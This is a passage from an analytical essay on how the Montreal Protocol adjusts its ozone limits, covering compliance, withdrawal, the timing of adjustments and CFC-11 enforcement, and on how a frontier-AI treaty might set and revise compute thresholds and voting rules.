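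The case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which the Meeting of the Parties elects for two-year terms. The committee tries to establish the facts and find "an amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A party involved in the case cannot help write the committee's recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision.

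UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* includes technical and financial help, formal cautions, and the suspension of treaty rights, such as those concerning trade and funding. It does not mention fines. The threat of losing access to the Multilateral Fund would be serious for a developing country but not for a rich one, which receives nothing from it.

If a developing country has notified the Secretariat of inadequate funding or technology, the other parties may not use the procedure against it until the parties have met to consider the matter. They can extend this extra protection if they need more time.

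In one of the procedure's early cases, Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it could not end CFC production by the start of 1996, the deadline set by adjustment. They supported international funding to help it comply and restricted its CFC exports. Russian production ended in 2000, about five years late. Russia's problem was mainly a lack of money, so the case does not show whether the procedure could persuade a government that could afford to comply but refused.

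### Leaving the treaty

Under Article 19, a party can withdraw by giving one year's notice, but only after it has been subject to the Protocol's first CFC limit for four years. An adjustment normally enters into force six months after the depositary circulates it, so a party that gives notice on the day of circulation will still be bound when the adjustment takes effect.

In practice, though, the party could often leave before the new limit applied, because the long lead times that make an adjustment easier to carry out also allow time to withdraw. A government that gave notice on 14 November 2007, for example, would have left the Protocol a year later. The HCFC adjustment would have bound it for its last six months as a party, but the first tighter limit did not apply until more than a year after that.

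A government cannot withdraw from one adjustment and keep the rest of the treaty. If it left the treaty, it would lose its vote, and a developing country would also lose its funding. A government that later rejoined would immediately have to meet the limits then in force, subject to any extra time the Protocol gives developing countries.

The trade rules also put countries outside the treaty at a disadvantage. Article 4 bans parties from importing CFCs and halons from non-parties (since 1990), exporting them to non-parties (since 1993), and trading HCFCs with non-parties (since 2004). Parties must also discourage the export to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies or loans for equipment that would help a non-party produce them. The United States goes further and bars its investors from investing in factories for CFCs, halons or HCFCs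 in non-party countries (U.S. Code).

When the Protocol was new, a country outside it could trade with other non-parties. Now every UN member state belongs, so a country that left could not lawfully buy the banned chemicals from any other member state or sell them to one. This would matter most to a country that imports all its refrigerant.

Article 4(8) lets the parties exempt a non-party from the trade bans if their meeting finds that the country fully complies with the control measures and has submitted data to prove it. A country that left because it disliked being outvoted could therefore keep its trade, but only if it still met the limits.

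For each chemical, the trade bans cover states outside the Protocol and states that have not agreed to the controls on that chemical. They do not automatically apply to a party that stays in the Protocol and breaks an adjustment. An adjustment binds every party, so the most natural reading is that a party that rejects one remains a party but is in breach. The other parties would have to use the non-compliance procedure to restrict its trade.

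The threat is also weaker for a large country that makes its own refrigerants and uses most of them at home. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* restricts imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs and halons, but not products containing HCFCs or HFCs. A country that left could therefore keep exporting air conditioners containing either, unless importing countries banned them under their own laws. The ban on trading HFCs themselves with non-parties does not start until 2033, so for now it gives a government little reason to accept a faster HFC schedule.

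## What the adjustments changed and how fast

The parties adopted seven rounds of adjustments between 1990 and 2018, and no party has left the Protocol over one. The United Nations' depositary record of the treaty, *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, lists all seven. In the table below, an end date is the first year in which the limit is zero, apart from exemptions and servicing allowances.

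| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Chemicals and countries | Old end date | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | CFCs, developed | None (50% cut from 1998) | 2000 |
| | | | Halons, developed | None (freeze only) | 2000 |
| Copenhagen | 25 Nov 1992 | 22 Sept 1993 | CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, developed | 2000 | 1996 |
| | | | Methyl chloroform, developed | 2005 | 1996 |
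| | | | Halons, developed | 2000 | 1994 |
| Vienna | 7 Dec 1995 | 5 Aug 1996 | Methyl bromide, developed | None (freeze only) | 2010 |
| | | | HCFCs, developing | None | 2040 |
| Montreal | 17 Sept 1997 | 5 June 1998 | Methyl bromide, developed | 2010 | 2005 |
| | | | Methyl bromide, developing | None (freeze only) | 2015 |
| Beijing | 3 Dec 1999 | 28 July 2000 | CFCs and halons that developed countries make for developing ones | None | 2010 |
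| | | | Methyl bromide, same | None | 2015 |
| Montreal | 21 Sept 2007 | 14 May 2008 | HCFCs, developed | 2030 | 2020 |
| | | | HCFCs, developing | 2040 | 2030 |
| Quito | 9 Nov 2018 | 21 June 2019 | HCFCs, all | No change | No change, but more permitted uses |

The parties sometimes chose the slower option. Developing countries could follow the CFC limits ten years late, and in Vienna the parties had to decide whether to count from the London or the Copenhagen dates. They chose the London dates, so the end date for these countries was 2010 instead of 2006.

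The Beijing round closed a gap in the earlier schedules. A developed country that had stopped using CFCs could still make them for developing countries, up to 15 per cent of its 1986 production, with no end date. The Beijing text, printed in the Ozone Secretariat's compilation *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaced this allowance with each country's actual average for 1995 to 1997. It then cut the allowance to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

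### CFCs in developed countries

The original Protocol would have left developed countries using half as many CFCs as in 1986, indefinitely. In London the parties replaced that schedule with deeper cuts ending in a ban from 2000. They also promised a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", as the London text of *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* puts it. The review led to the Copenhagen schedule, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) sets out. The table shows how much CFC each version allowed a developed country to consume, as a percentage of its 1986 level:

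| Year | 1987 text | London | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The London schedule was briefly looser than the one it replaced, because it dropped the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993. A country could legally have stayed at its 1986 level for another year and a half, but the Copenhagen adjustments replaced that schedule before this made much difference.

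A country that consumed 100 weighted tonnes in 1986 would have been allowed 1,025 tonnes between 1993 and 2009 under the original text, 345 under the London schedule and 150 under the Copenhagen schedule. London therefore cut the allowance by 680 tonnes and Copenhagen by another 195. London made the largest change by ending a permanent allowance, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the final date of 1996. These figures are ceilings, and some countries used much less.

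### Adjustments against amendments

What varies most between adjustments is how long the depositary takes to send the notice that starts the six-month wait. This took six weeks in 2018 and almost seventeen after the Copenhagen meeting. At four meetings the parties adopted an amendment as well, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the months from adoption to entry into force:

| Meeting | Adjustment | Amendment |
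|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 8 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 10 | 19 |
| Vienna, 1995 | 8 | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | 9 | 26 |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8 | 27 |
| Montreal, 2007 | 8 | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | 27 |
| Quito, 2018 | 7 | None |

At the London, Copenhagen, Montreal and Beijing meetings, the adjustment took effect between 9 and 19 months before the amendment. The dates for the London Amendment and the Copenhagen adjustment come from the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and those for the Montreal and Beijing Amendments come from two other UN documents, *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal* and *Corrigenda to Statements of Treaties and International Agreements*.

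The adjustments' advantage is larger than that comparison suggests, because many states ratified amendments years after they entered into force. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 brought HCFCs and methyl bromide under control. According to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the United States ratified it in March 1994, India and China joined in 2003, Russia in December 2005 and Nepal in May 2012. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* dates ratification of the first four amendments by every party to 2014, 24 years after the London meeting. The adjustments from the same meetings bound every party within ten months.

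As with HFCs, an adjustment could not bind a state that had not accepted the underlying amendment. In 1996 the Vienna adjustment gave developing countries their first dates for limiting HCFCs, but China did not agree to control HCFCs until seven years later. The delay made no practical difference because the first limit under the Vienna schedule was not due until 2016, but it would have mattered if the parties had wanted a cut in 1998.

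### From the expert report to the first cut

The eight months from adoption to entry into force are only part of the time it takes to tighten a limit. The 2007 HCFC changes entered into force 14 months after the American proposal, and the first tighter limit began almost three years after it. Including the year of expert work before the proposal, the changes took a little over two years to enter into force, and the first tighter limit took almost four years to begin.

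The rules imply a rough minimum of 26 months for an adjustment. The experts take twelve months, the notice of a proposal six, the depositary about two, and entry into force another six. This assumes that a government has its proposal ready on the day the report comes out and that the yearly meeting falls exactly six months later. If an existing assessment covers the subject, the minimum is about 14 months.

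The adjustment procedure saves time only after adoption. Before that, an amendment also needs six months' notice and a meeting, and governments would want expert advice on it anyway.

How soon an adjustment affects companies depends mainly on the dates the parties choose. After London, four and a half years passed before the first real cut in CFCs. At Copenhagen in late November 1992, the parties required developed countries to cut CFCs to a quarter of their 1986 level, and to stop producing halons, from January 1994. That was 13 months after adoption and only three months after the adjustment entered into force. Companies that waited for the legal formalities before preparing could not have met those dates.

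### Chlorine, ozone and skin cancer

Scientists track the threat to ozone with a measure called equivalent effective chlorine. It adds up the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, giving bromine extra weight because a bromine atom destroys far more ozone than a chlorine atom. The Protocol's scientific panel estimated in its 1998 assessment that, with no treaty and use of ozone-depleting chemicals growing by 3 per cent a year, the measure would have reached at least 17 parts per billion in 2050, about five times the 1998 level. Ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live, would have been at least 50 per cent.

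The 1987 limits would have slowed the rise in chlorine but not stopped it. The panel concluded that the ozone layer could not have recovered without the revisions of London, Copenhagen and Vienna. In its later projections for each version of the treaty, chlorine kept rising under the original limits and rose more slowly under the London ones. It fell only under the Copenhagen limits and those that followed.

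London made the larger difference in the table of CFC ceilings, but that table covers only CFCs in developed countries. London left HCFCs and methyl bromide unlimited, and allowed methyl chloroform until 2005.

Harry Slaper and colleagues extended the comparison to human health in a 1996 *Nature* article. Their model calculated ozone loss from emissions, ultraviolet light from ozone loss, and skin cancer from ultraviolet light, for the United States and north-west Europe. The skin cancer rate would have quadrupled by 2100 with no limits and doubled under the 1987 text. With the Copenhagen limits, it would peak around 2060 at almost 10 per cent above normal. The later figures depend on assumptions about behaviour and emissions over a century, but small errors in the model could not explain the difference between a doubling and a 10 per cent rise.

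These studies treat each revision as a package, so they cannot separate the effect of adjustments from that of amendments. Methyl chloroform is an example of a chemical that both affected. The London Amendment put this solvent under control, with an end date of 2005 for developed countries. Two years later the parties used an adjustment to bring the date forward to 1996, as the Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) records. Methyl chloroform lasts only about five years in the air, compared with about 50 for CFC-11 and 100 for CFC-12, so its concentration fell soon after production did. That fall accounted for most of the early decline in chlorine in the lower atmosphere. The decline would have come years later without the adjustment, which was possible only because the amendment had already set an end date.

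The panel's 2022 assessment used models that combine atmospheric chemistry with climate to project when ozone would return to its 1980 level if countries kept to the present limits. The projected dates were around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Measurements support the direction of these projections. By 2022 the combined level of chlorine and bromine over the mid-latitudes had fallen about halfway from its peak to its 1980 level. The Ozone Secretariat said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The remaining delay in recovery is mostly due to gases already in the air.

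### Did the procedure cause the cuts?

Governments and companies had often decided to cut CFCs before the parties adjusted the limits. In March 1988 DuPont, an American chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. A year later the European Community agreed to end CFCs by 2000, the deadline the London meeting later set for all developed countries. In February 1992, after NASA had measured high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over northern regions, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop production by the end of 1995. The Copenhagen meeting adopted the same deadline nine months later, and the Community met it a year early. This sequence suggests that the adjustments largely formalized what the biggest producers had already decided.

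The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler made a related argument in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). They compared how much countries had cut CFCs in the late 1980s and found that richer countries cut more, a pattern consistent with countries acting in their own interest. They concluded that the Protocol had mostly codified cuts that countries were willing to make anyway. But their evidence comes from the years before the first adjustment, and countries that were willing to make moderate cuts early on may not have been willing to phase out CFCs completely.

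The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre gives the best-known account of why the ozone case was unusual in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol: Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular* (2000). She credits the treaty's design, including its ability to respond to new science, but argues that it worked in favourable conditions. A few companies in a few countries made most of the chemicals. They were also well placed to make the substitutes, so the industry that could have fought the limits came to have an interest in them. A ban on the old chemicals removed cheaper competitors to the new ones.

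DuPont's history supports DeSombre's point about the company's interests, but it also suggests that the substitutes depended on regulation. DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American limits began to look unlikely. It started again in 1986, when they looked likely, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told American senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere as well as the Antarctic, and DuPont announced its withdrawal on 24 March.

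So the controls came before cheap substitutes. HFC-134a, the main replacement in car air conditioners and domestic refrigerators, went on sale in the early 1990s at several times the price of the CFC it replaced. No company would have built a factory for it without expecting governments to take the cheaper CFC off the market. National laws and taxes created part of that expectation, but a company that sells worldwide also needs to know that its foreign competitors will face the same rule. An adjustment that bound every party could give that assurance faster than an amendment.

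The effect of the adjustment procedure can be estimated from ratification dates. Suppose the parties had put the 1996 end date for CFCs in the Copenhagen Amendment instead of in an adjustment, and states had ratified the amendment on the same dates. France approved it on 3 January 1996, two days after the CFC deadline. Switzerland, Austria and Poland followed later that year, Belgium in 1997 and Portugal in 1998. None of these states would have had a treaty duty to stop on time. This would have made little difference in France, Belgium and Portugal, because Community law required them to stop anyway.

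Russia is a better test because it had no plan of its own to stop by 1996. If the 1996 date had been in the amendment, it would not have applied to Russia until 2006, and Russia would have had no reason to report in 1995 that it would miss it. But Russian production continued until 2000, the deadline originally set in London. The Copenhagen date may have brought Russia attention and funding without making it stop any sooner than the London date would have.

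The evidence that an adjustment itself had an effect is stronger for HCFCs in developing countries. These countries' use was growing before the 2007 adjustment. According to the Ozone Secretariat's timeline, they froze it in 2013 and had cut it by 10 per cent by 2015, as the adjusted schedule required. The Multilateral Fund paid for much of this, so the limits were not the only cause. But unlike the United States and the Community with CFCs, most of these governments had not already chosen the same dates at home.

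The procedure therefore seems to have mattered more for the countries that followed than for those that led. It turned the leaders' national decisions into a common obligation that a later government could not quietly reverse. It gave many of the others a deadline they would probably not have chosen themselves, and the fund made meeting it affordable.

### CFC-11 after the ban

By 2010 the limit on CFC production was zero for every party, and countries reported producing almost none. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. Old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink as the equipment disappears, so the most likely explanation was that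 someone had started making the gas again.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues looked for the source in a 2019 study, also in *Nature*. They took measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and traced the air back along the winds that had carried it there. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. No station was close enough to most other industrial regions to show where the rest came from. Meanwhile, 18 foam makers in ten Chinese provinces had told EIA investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

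The HCFC schedule may have contributed to the new emissions. Many of these companies were supposed to be making their foam with an HCFC, and developing countries had to freeze HCFCs from 2013, about when the emissions began. A shortage of the legal gas would have made the illegal one more attractive, though the timing alone does not prove that this happened.

The parties took up CFC-11 in Quito in November 2018, at the same meeting that widened the permitted uses of HCFCs. The meeting was attended by 144 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 November 2018* (2018). An adjustment would not have helped, because the limit on CFC-11 was already zero. Instead, the parties unanimously ordered two of the expert panels to investigate the CFC-11 emissions and their possible sources, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2018). Battesti (2018), writing in the refrigeration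 trade press, reported that they also committed to sharing any data they had on illegal production and use.

China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Montzka and colleagues found in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase. The extra emissions were small compared with those of the late 1980s, when the world released more than 300,000 tonnes a year, and they ended early enough to delay the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. But the illegal production went on for about six years before anyone outside the industry noticed it. Scientists discovered it with instruments that the Protocol does not require any party to operate. The Protocol's reporting did not reveal it, because governments cannot report production that illegal factories hide from them.

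The parties still have not filled the gaps in that network. In Kigali in November 2026 they discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also failed to agree on a decision about licensing, data reporting and illegal trade. On the unexplained HFC-23 emissions, they asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their atmospheric measurements voluntarily.

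## Writing an adjustable schedule for frontier AI

The Montreal Protocol's limits were already in force when its parties first adjusted them. No treaty in force in late 2026 limits the training or use of frontier AI, so governments would have to agree at the same time on the first limits and on a way of changing them.

The closest candidate is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which countries outside Europe can also join. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.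 The EU is not a member of the Council, so none of those three has been received. Even in force, the convention would set general duties and no numerical limits, which makes it more like the Vienna Convention of 1985 than the Montreal Protocol.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed to talk about AI but not to cap training runs. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They also established a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House calls the dialogue's subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work,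 according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### Who changes the limits in the published drafts

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit AI training. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is already above the proposed limit.

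An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would handle changes to the numerical limits, and either council member could veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Under one article the technical body proposes them, but under another it makes them itself, and they stand unless a council member vetoes them.

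Whatever the two council members accepted would bind all other parties. Those parties could recommend amendments but not vote on them, and even amendments to the main text would take effect as soon as the council agreed. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Withdrawing from the Montreal Protocol is much less burdensome.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at the same figure of 10^24, with regulation from 10^21 upwards. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. A future agency would adjust both thresholds, but the parties would still have to negotiate its creation. The articles on thresholds do not set a majority for either the meeting or the agency.

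*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. It does not explain what happens if the American and Chinese institutes want different thresholds.

A different approach puts the rules inside the chip. Onni Aarne and James Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips with a secure component that checks what the chip is doing. In one version, the component only helps a country prove that it has complied. In another, it enforces international rules, which governments change by sending the chips a cryptographically signed update. The number of signatures the chips require would then be the voting rule in practice, even if the treaty specified a different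 one.

| Draft | Who changes the limit | Majority needed | Are dissenters bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence agreement, 2025 | Technical body, under a US-China council | Both council members | Other parties are; the US and China can veto |
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | A future agency, with a yearly review by the parties | Not set | Not stated |
| Conditional safety treaty, 2025 | AI safety institutes | Not set | Not stated |
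| Hardware guarantees, 2025 | Holders of the signing keys | As many signatures as the chips require | Yes, if their chips accept the update |

None of the three treaty drafts has a counterpart to Article 2(9), under which a defined majority of all the parties can bind the rest. Two of them leave out the voting rule, which governments would probably fight over longest. The third, the superintelligence draft, gives two states a veto and the others no vote.

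### How the Chemical Weapons Convention changes its lists

Scher and colleagues' draft could more closely copy a precedent they mention, Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Under Article XV, a single party can block an amendment by voting against it, but technical changes to the annexes, such as revisions to the lists of chemicals, are much easier to make.

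Any party can propose a change. The Convention's executive council, which has 41 members, must make a recommendation within 90 days. If it recommends the change, the parties have another 90 days to object, and the change is approved if none does. An objection sends the proposal to the full conference of the parties, which can adopt it by two thirds of those voting if consensus fails. An approved change binds every party, including any that objected, 180 days after the director-general announces the approval, unless the council or the conference sets a different period.

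Unlike an ozone adjustment, this procedure can add a new chemical, because the Convention's main text already bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. A state that ratified the Convention therefore accepted a ban that covers nerve agents not yet invented. The lists mainly determine what governments must declare and let inspectors see.

The parties first changed the lists in 2019. In March 2018 attackers had poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-designed nerve agents that the lists did not include. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents, and Russia followed with another proposal. The council recommended the three countries' proposal in January 2019, but an objection kept it from passing automatically. In November the conference adopted that proposal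 and a revised version of Russia's by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

The process took about 20 months, although the steps in Article XV add up to roughly a year when nobody objects. The parties again avoided a vote, so this case, like the ozone adjustments, does not show how a major power would respond to losing one. It does show that governments on opposite sides of a dispute over a poisoning could update a technical list under a rule that let neither opt out of the change.

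### What to put on the list

An AI agreement needs an equivalent of the Protocol's controlled substances. The drafts mostly use training compute, because governments can define it and estimate it before a run begins. They could also list chip clusters, which inspectors can count. Capabilities are closer to what governments fear, but Scher and colleagues rejected them as the basis for a limit because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A capability test could still trigger a review of the compute limits.

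An adjustment could not cover anything left off the list, just as it could not cover HFCs. In AI, the most likely counterpart to HFCs is the computation a model uses after training, when it works through a problem. Models can get better answers by using more of it, and Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether thresholds should count it at all. If the treaty listed only training compute, limiting this computation later would require an amendment. The drafters could avoid this by listing it from the start, with a duty to report it but no cap. They would also have to define it as a controlled activity to avoid the gap that initially existed for HCFCs.

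Limits on training and on cluster size also depend on each other. The superintelligence draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. If the parties lowered the ban to 10^23, an unmonitored cluster could break it in about 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, they would have to cut the permitted cluster to fewer than two chips. A clause that let them adjust one limit without the other could therefore shorten the time an unmonitored cluster needs to break the ban.

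### A unit for uneven methods

An AI treaty might weight each training run by the efficiency of its methods, as the Montreal Protocol weights chemicals by the damage they do to the ozone layer. Suppose methods from 2027, the reference year, have a weight of 1, and the limit is 10^24 weighted operations. A run of 5 × 10^23 operations with 2027 methods would be legal. If a later method got the same result with a third of the compute, its weight would be 3, and a run of the same size using that method would count as 1.5 × 10^24 weighted operations and exceed the limit.

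The superintelligence draft contains a possible basis for such a system. It would limit monitored training runs to techniques on an approved list. The technical body could give each technique a weight when approving it, and the parties could adjust the weights as they learned more.

The weights would be far less certain than ozone-depleting potentials. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but the data were consistent with halving times from five to fourteen months. Over three years, that range gives a weight between 6 and 147. The ozone parties' revision of methyl bromide's potential was tiny by comparison. A company facing a ban would have strong reason to argue for the low end of the range, and often only the company would have the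 evidence.

Plain operations are therefore the safer unit, with the parties lowering the limit as methods improve. Even this unit needs a careful definition. Miotti's 2023 draft and the 2025 superintelligence draft set their limits at the same number but count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the superintelligence draft uses the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation converts to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would be legal under the 2023 draft but exceed the limit under the 2025 draft, which would count it as 1.2 × 10^24.

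### Baselines and the ratified core

An AI treaty could copy the ozone baselines by capping each country's total computing power at a share of its current level. That would preserve the current ranking, since a country with five times its rival's computing power would still have five times as much after both halved theirs. If the baseline year were in the future, each government would also have a reason to add computing power quickly before then.

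A cap on each training run needs no national baseline and applies equally to every country, but it doesn't limit the number of runs or cover models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them free to download. Their draft would let people keep using these models but forbid training them further above 10^23 operations. Like the CFCs in old refrigerators, these models are a leftover stock, but copying them does not use them up.

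In the worst case, an adjustment under an AI treaty could harm a state far more than losing the eight original ozone-depleting chemicals would. A training limit of zero would ban nearly all machine learning, including spam filters and medical imaging. The treaty's ratified text should therefore set a floor, such as 10^22 operations, and require an amendment to lower the limit below it.

The treaty text would also have to specify which numbers the parties may adjust, to avoid a repeat of the 1989 arguments about new kinds of limit. A reasonable list would be the training thresholds, the permitted cluster size, the conversion rules for the unit, and the dates. Inspection rules probably belong in the ratified part. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory, from its simplified procedure for changes. Governments may be unwilling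 to accept new rights of entry to their military sites through such a procedure, even if they accept new numbers from a technical body.

The superintelligence draft has hardly any ratified core in this sense, because the council can amend the main text without further ratification. For the United States, this would raise the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided in the methyl bromide case, with far more at stake.

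### Raising limits as well as lowering them

Like the Montreal Protocol, an AI treaty would probably have to allow its limits to be loosened, since some governments would join only if they expected the limits to end once researchers had made advanced AI safe. Miotti's draft would let the agency lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

Scher and colleagues regard their consensus rule as a protection against pressure to relax the thresholds. The rule does protect the number, but unlike a fixed limit on CFCs, a fixed limit on training compute weakens steadily, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. A council member that wanted looser controls could therefore get them over time by vetoing every change.

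Requiring the same majority to raise a threshold as to lower it, as in Article 2(9), is therefore not neutral here. The drafters could correct for this by letting a simple majority of the council lower a threshold but requiring unanimity to raise it. In a council of two, a simple majority is both members, so this would make no difference until a third member joined.

### Votes weighted by compute

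If an AI treaty copied the ozone voting rule of 1987, supporters of a change would need two thirds of the votes and at least half of the parties' combined computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

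| Opponents of a proposal | Share held by the remaining countries | Can they block it on compute? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | Yes |
| China | 85% | No |
| All countries except the United States | 75% | No |

The United States could veto a proposal by itself. China and all the other countries together could defeat an American proposal only by denying it two thirds of the parties' votes. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, China would hold about 60 per cent of the parties' compute and would have the veto instead.

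The estimate counted only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and construction since early 2025 may also have shifted the shares. It could be wrong by a fair amount without changing the result, since the United States would keep its veto as long as it hosted more than half of the total. A bigger uncertainty is whether an American-owned data centre in the Gulf would count as American compute or as the host country's.

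China would have no reason to accept this rule. Raising the requirement from half of all compute to 90 per cent would give it a veto too, since the other countries together would have only 85 per cent, but simply giving each of the two countries a veto would be easier. Weighting by compute would also reward the behaviour the treaty was meant to restrain, because a country could gain votes by building data centres. The parties could freeze the weights at their level on a fixed date, but then a country that became a major AI power later would never get votes in proportion to its compute.

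A version of the ozone treaty's current double majority looks more promising. The parties could require a majority of the countries that host frontier developers and a majority of the rest. Whether the United States or China could block a change alone would depend on the size of the first group. If it contained only those two countries, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto. With three members, two votes would be enough, and either power could be outvoted. With five, it would take three votes. The superintelligence draft allows the council to grow but keeps the consensus rule, so each new member would add another veto.

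The United States and China would most likely insist on vetoes, at least at first. A treaty on those terms could still do part of what Article 2(9) does, because a limit that both accepted would bind every other party without new ratifications. But middle-sized AI powers might well refuse to join a treaty that bound them to limits they had no vote on. They would be more likely to join if each limit also needed a majority of their votes, though this would give the United States and China less control.

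### Fourteen months of AI progress

An adjustment takes about 14 months from notice to entry into force. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, a run at a fixed threshold could by then achieve what took about 3.6 times as much compute at the time of notice. The central estimate by Ho and colleagues gives a similar factor of 3.4. By the time a lower limit took effect, a legal run of 10^24 operations could match what a run slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3's would have achieved when the proposal went out.

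The table shows how many times more a fixed threshold would allow after various delays, for the middle and both ends of their range:

| Delay | Compute needed halves every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 8 months (adoption to entry into force) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 months (with notice) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 26 months (with a new assessment) | 3.6 | 9.5 | 37 |

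The true rate in 2026 may be towards the right of the table. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, before developers began putting large amounts of compute into training models to reason. AI also now does a growing share of AI research. But the superintelligence draft would also restrict research into better methods. If those restrictions worked, thresholds would weaken more slowly and the delay would matter less.

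Test scores also show how fast frontier AI is changing. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments, in March 2026. At launch, humans could solve all of them and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

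If a government had responded to the test's launch by proposing a lower compute limit that same month, the parties could have adopted it in September under the ozone timetable. The depositary would have circulated it in November, just as models were solving most of the test, and it would have entered into force in May 2027.

The scores show that a capability can go from nearly absent to common in less time than the ozone procedure takes after an expert report. They cannot replace the figures in the table, because they do not measure efficiency. More compute, better methods and training for this kind of task could all have contributed to the rise, and a score can climb steeply once models learn the one skill a test depends on.

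### Aiming ahead and automatic steps

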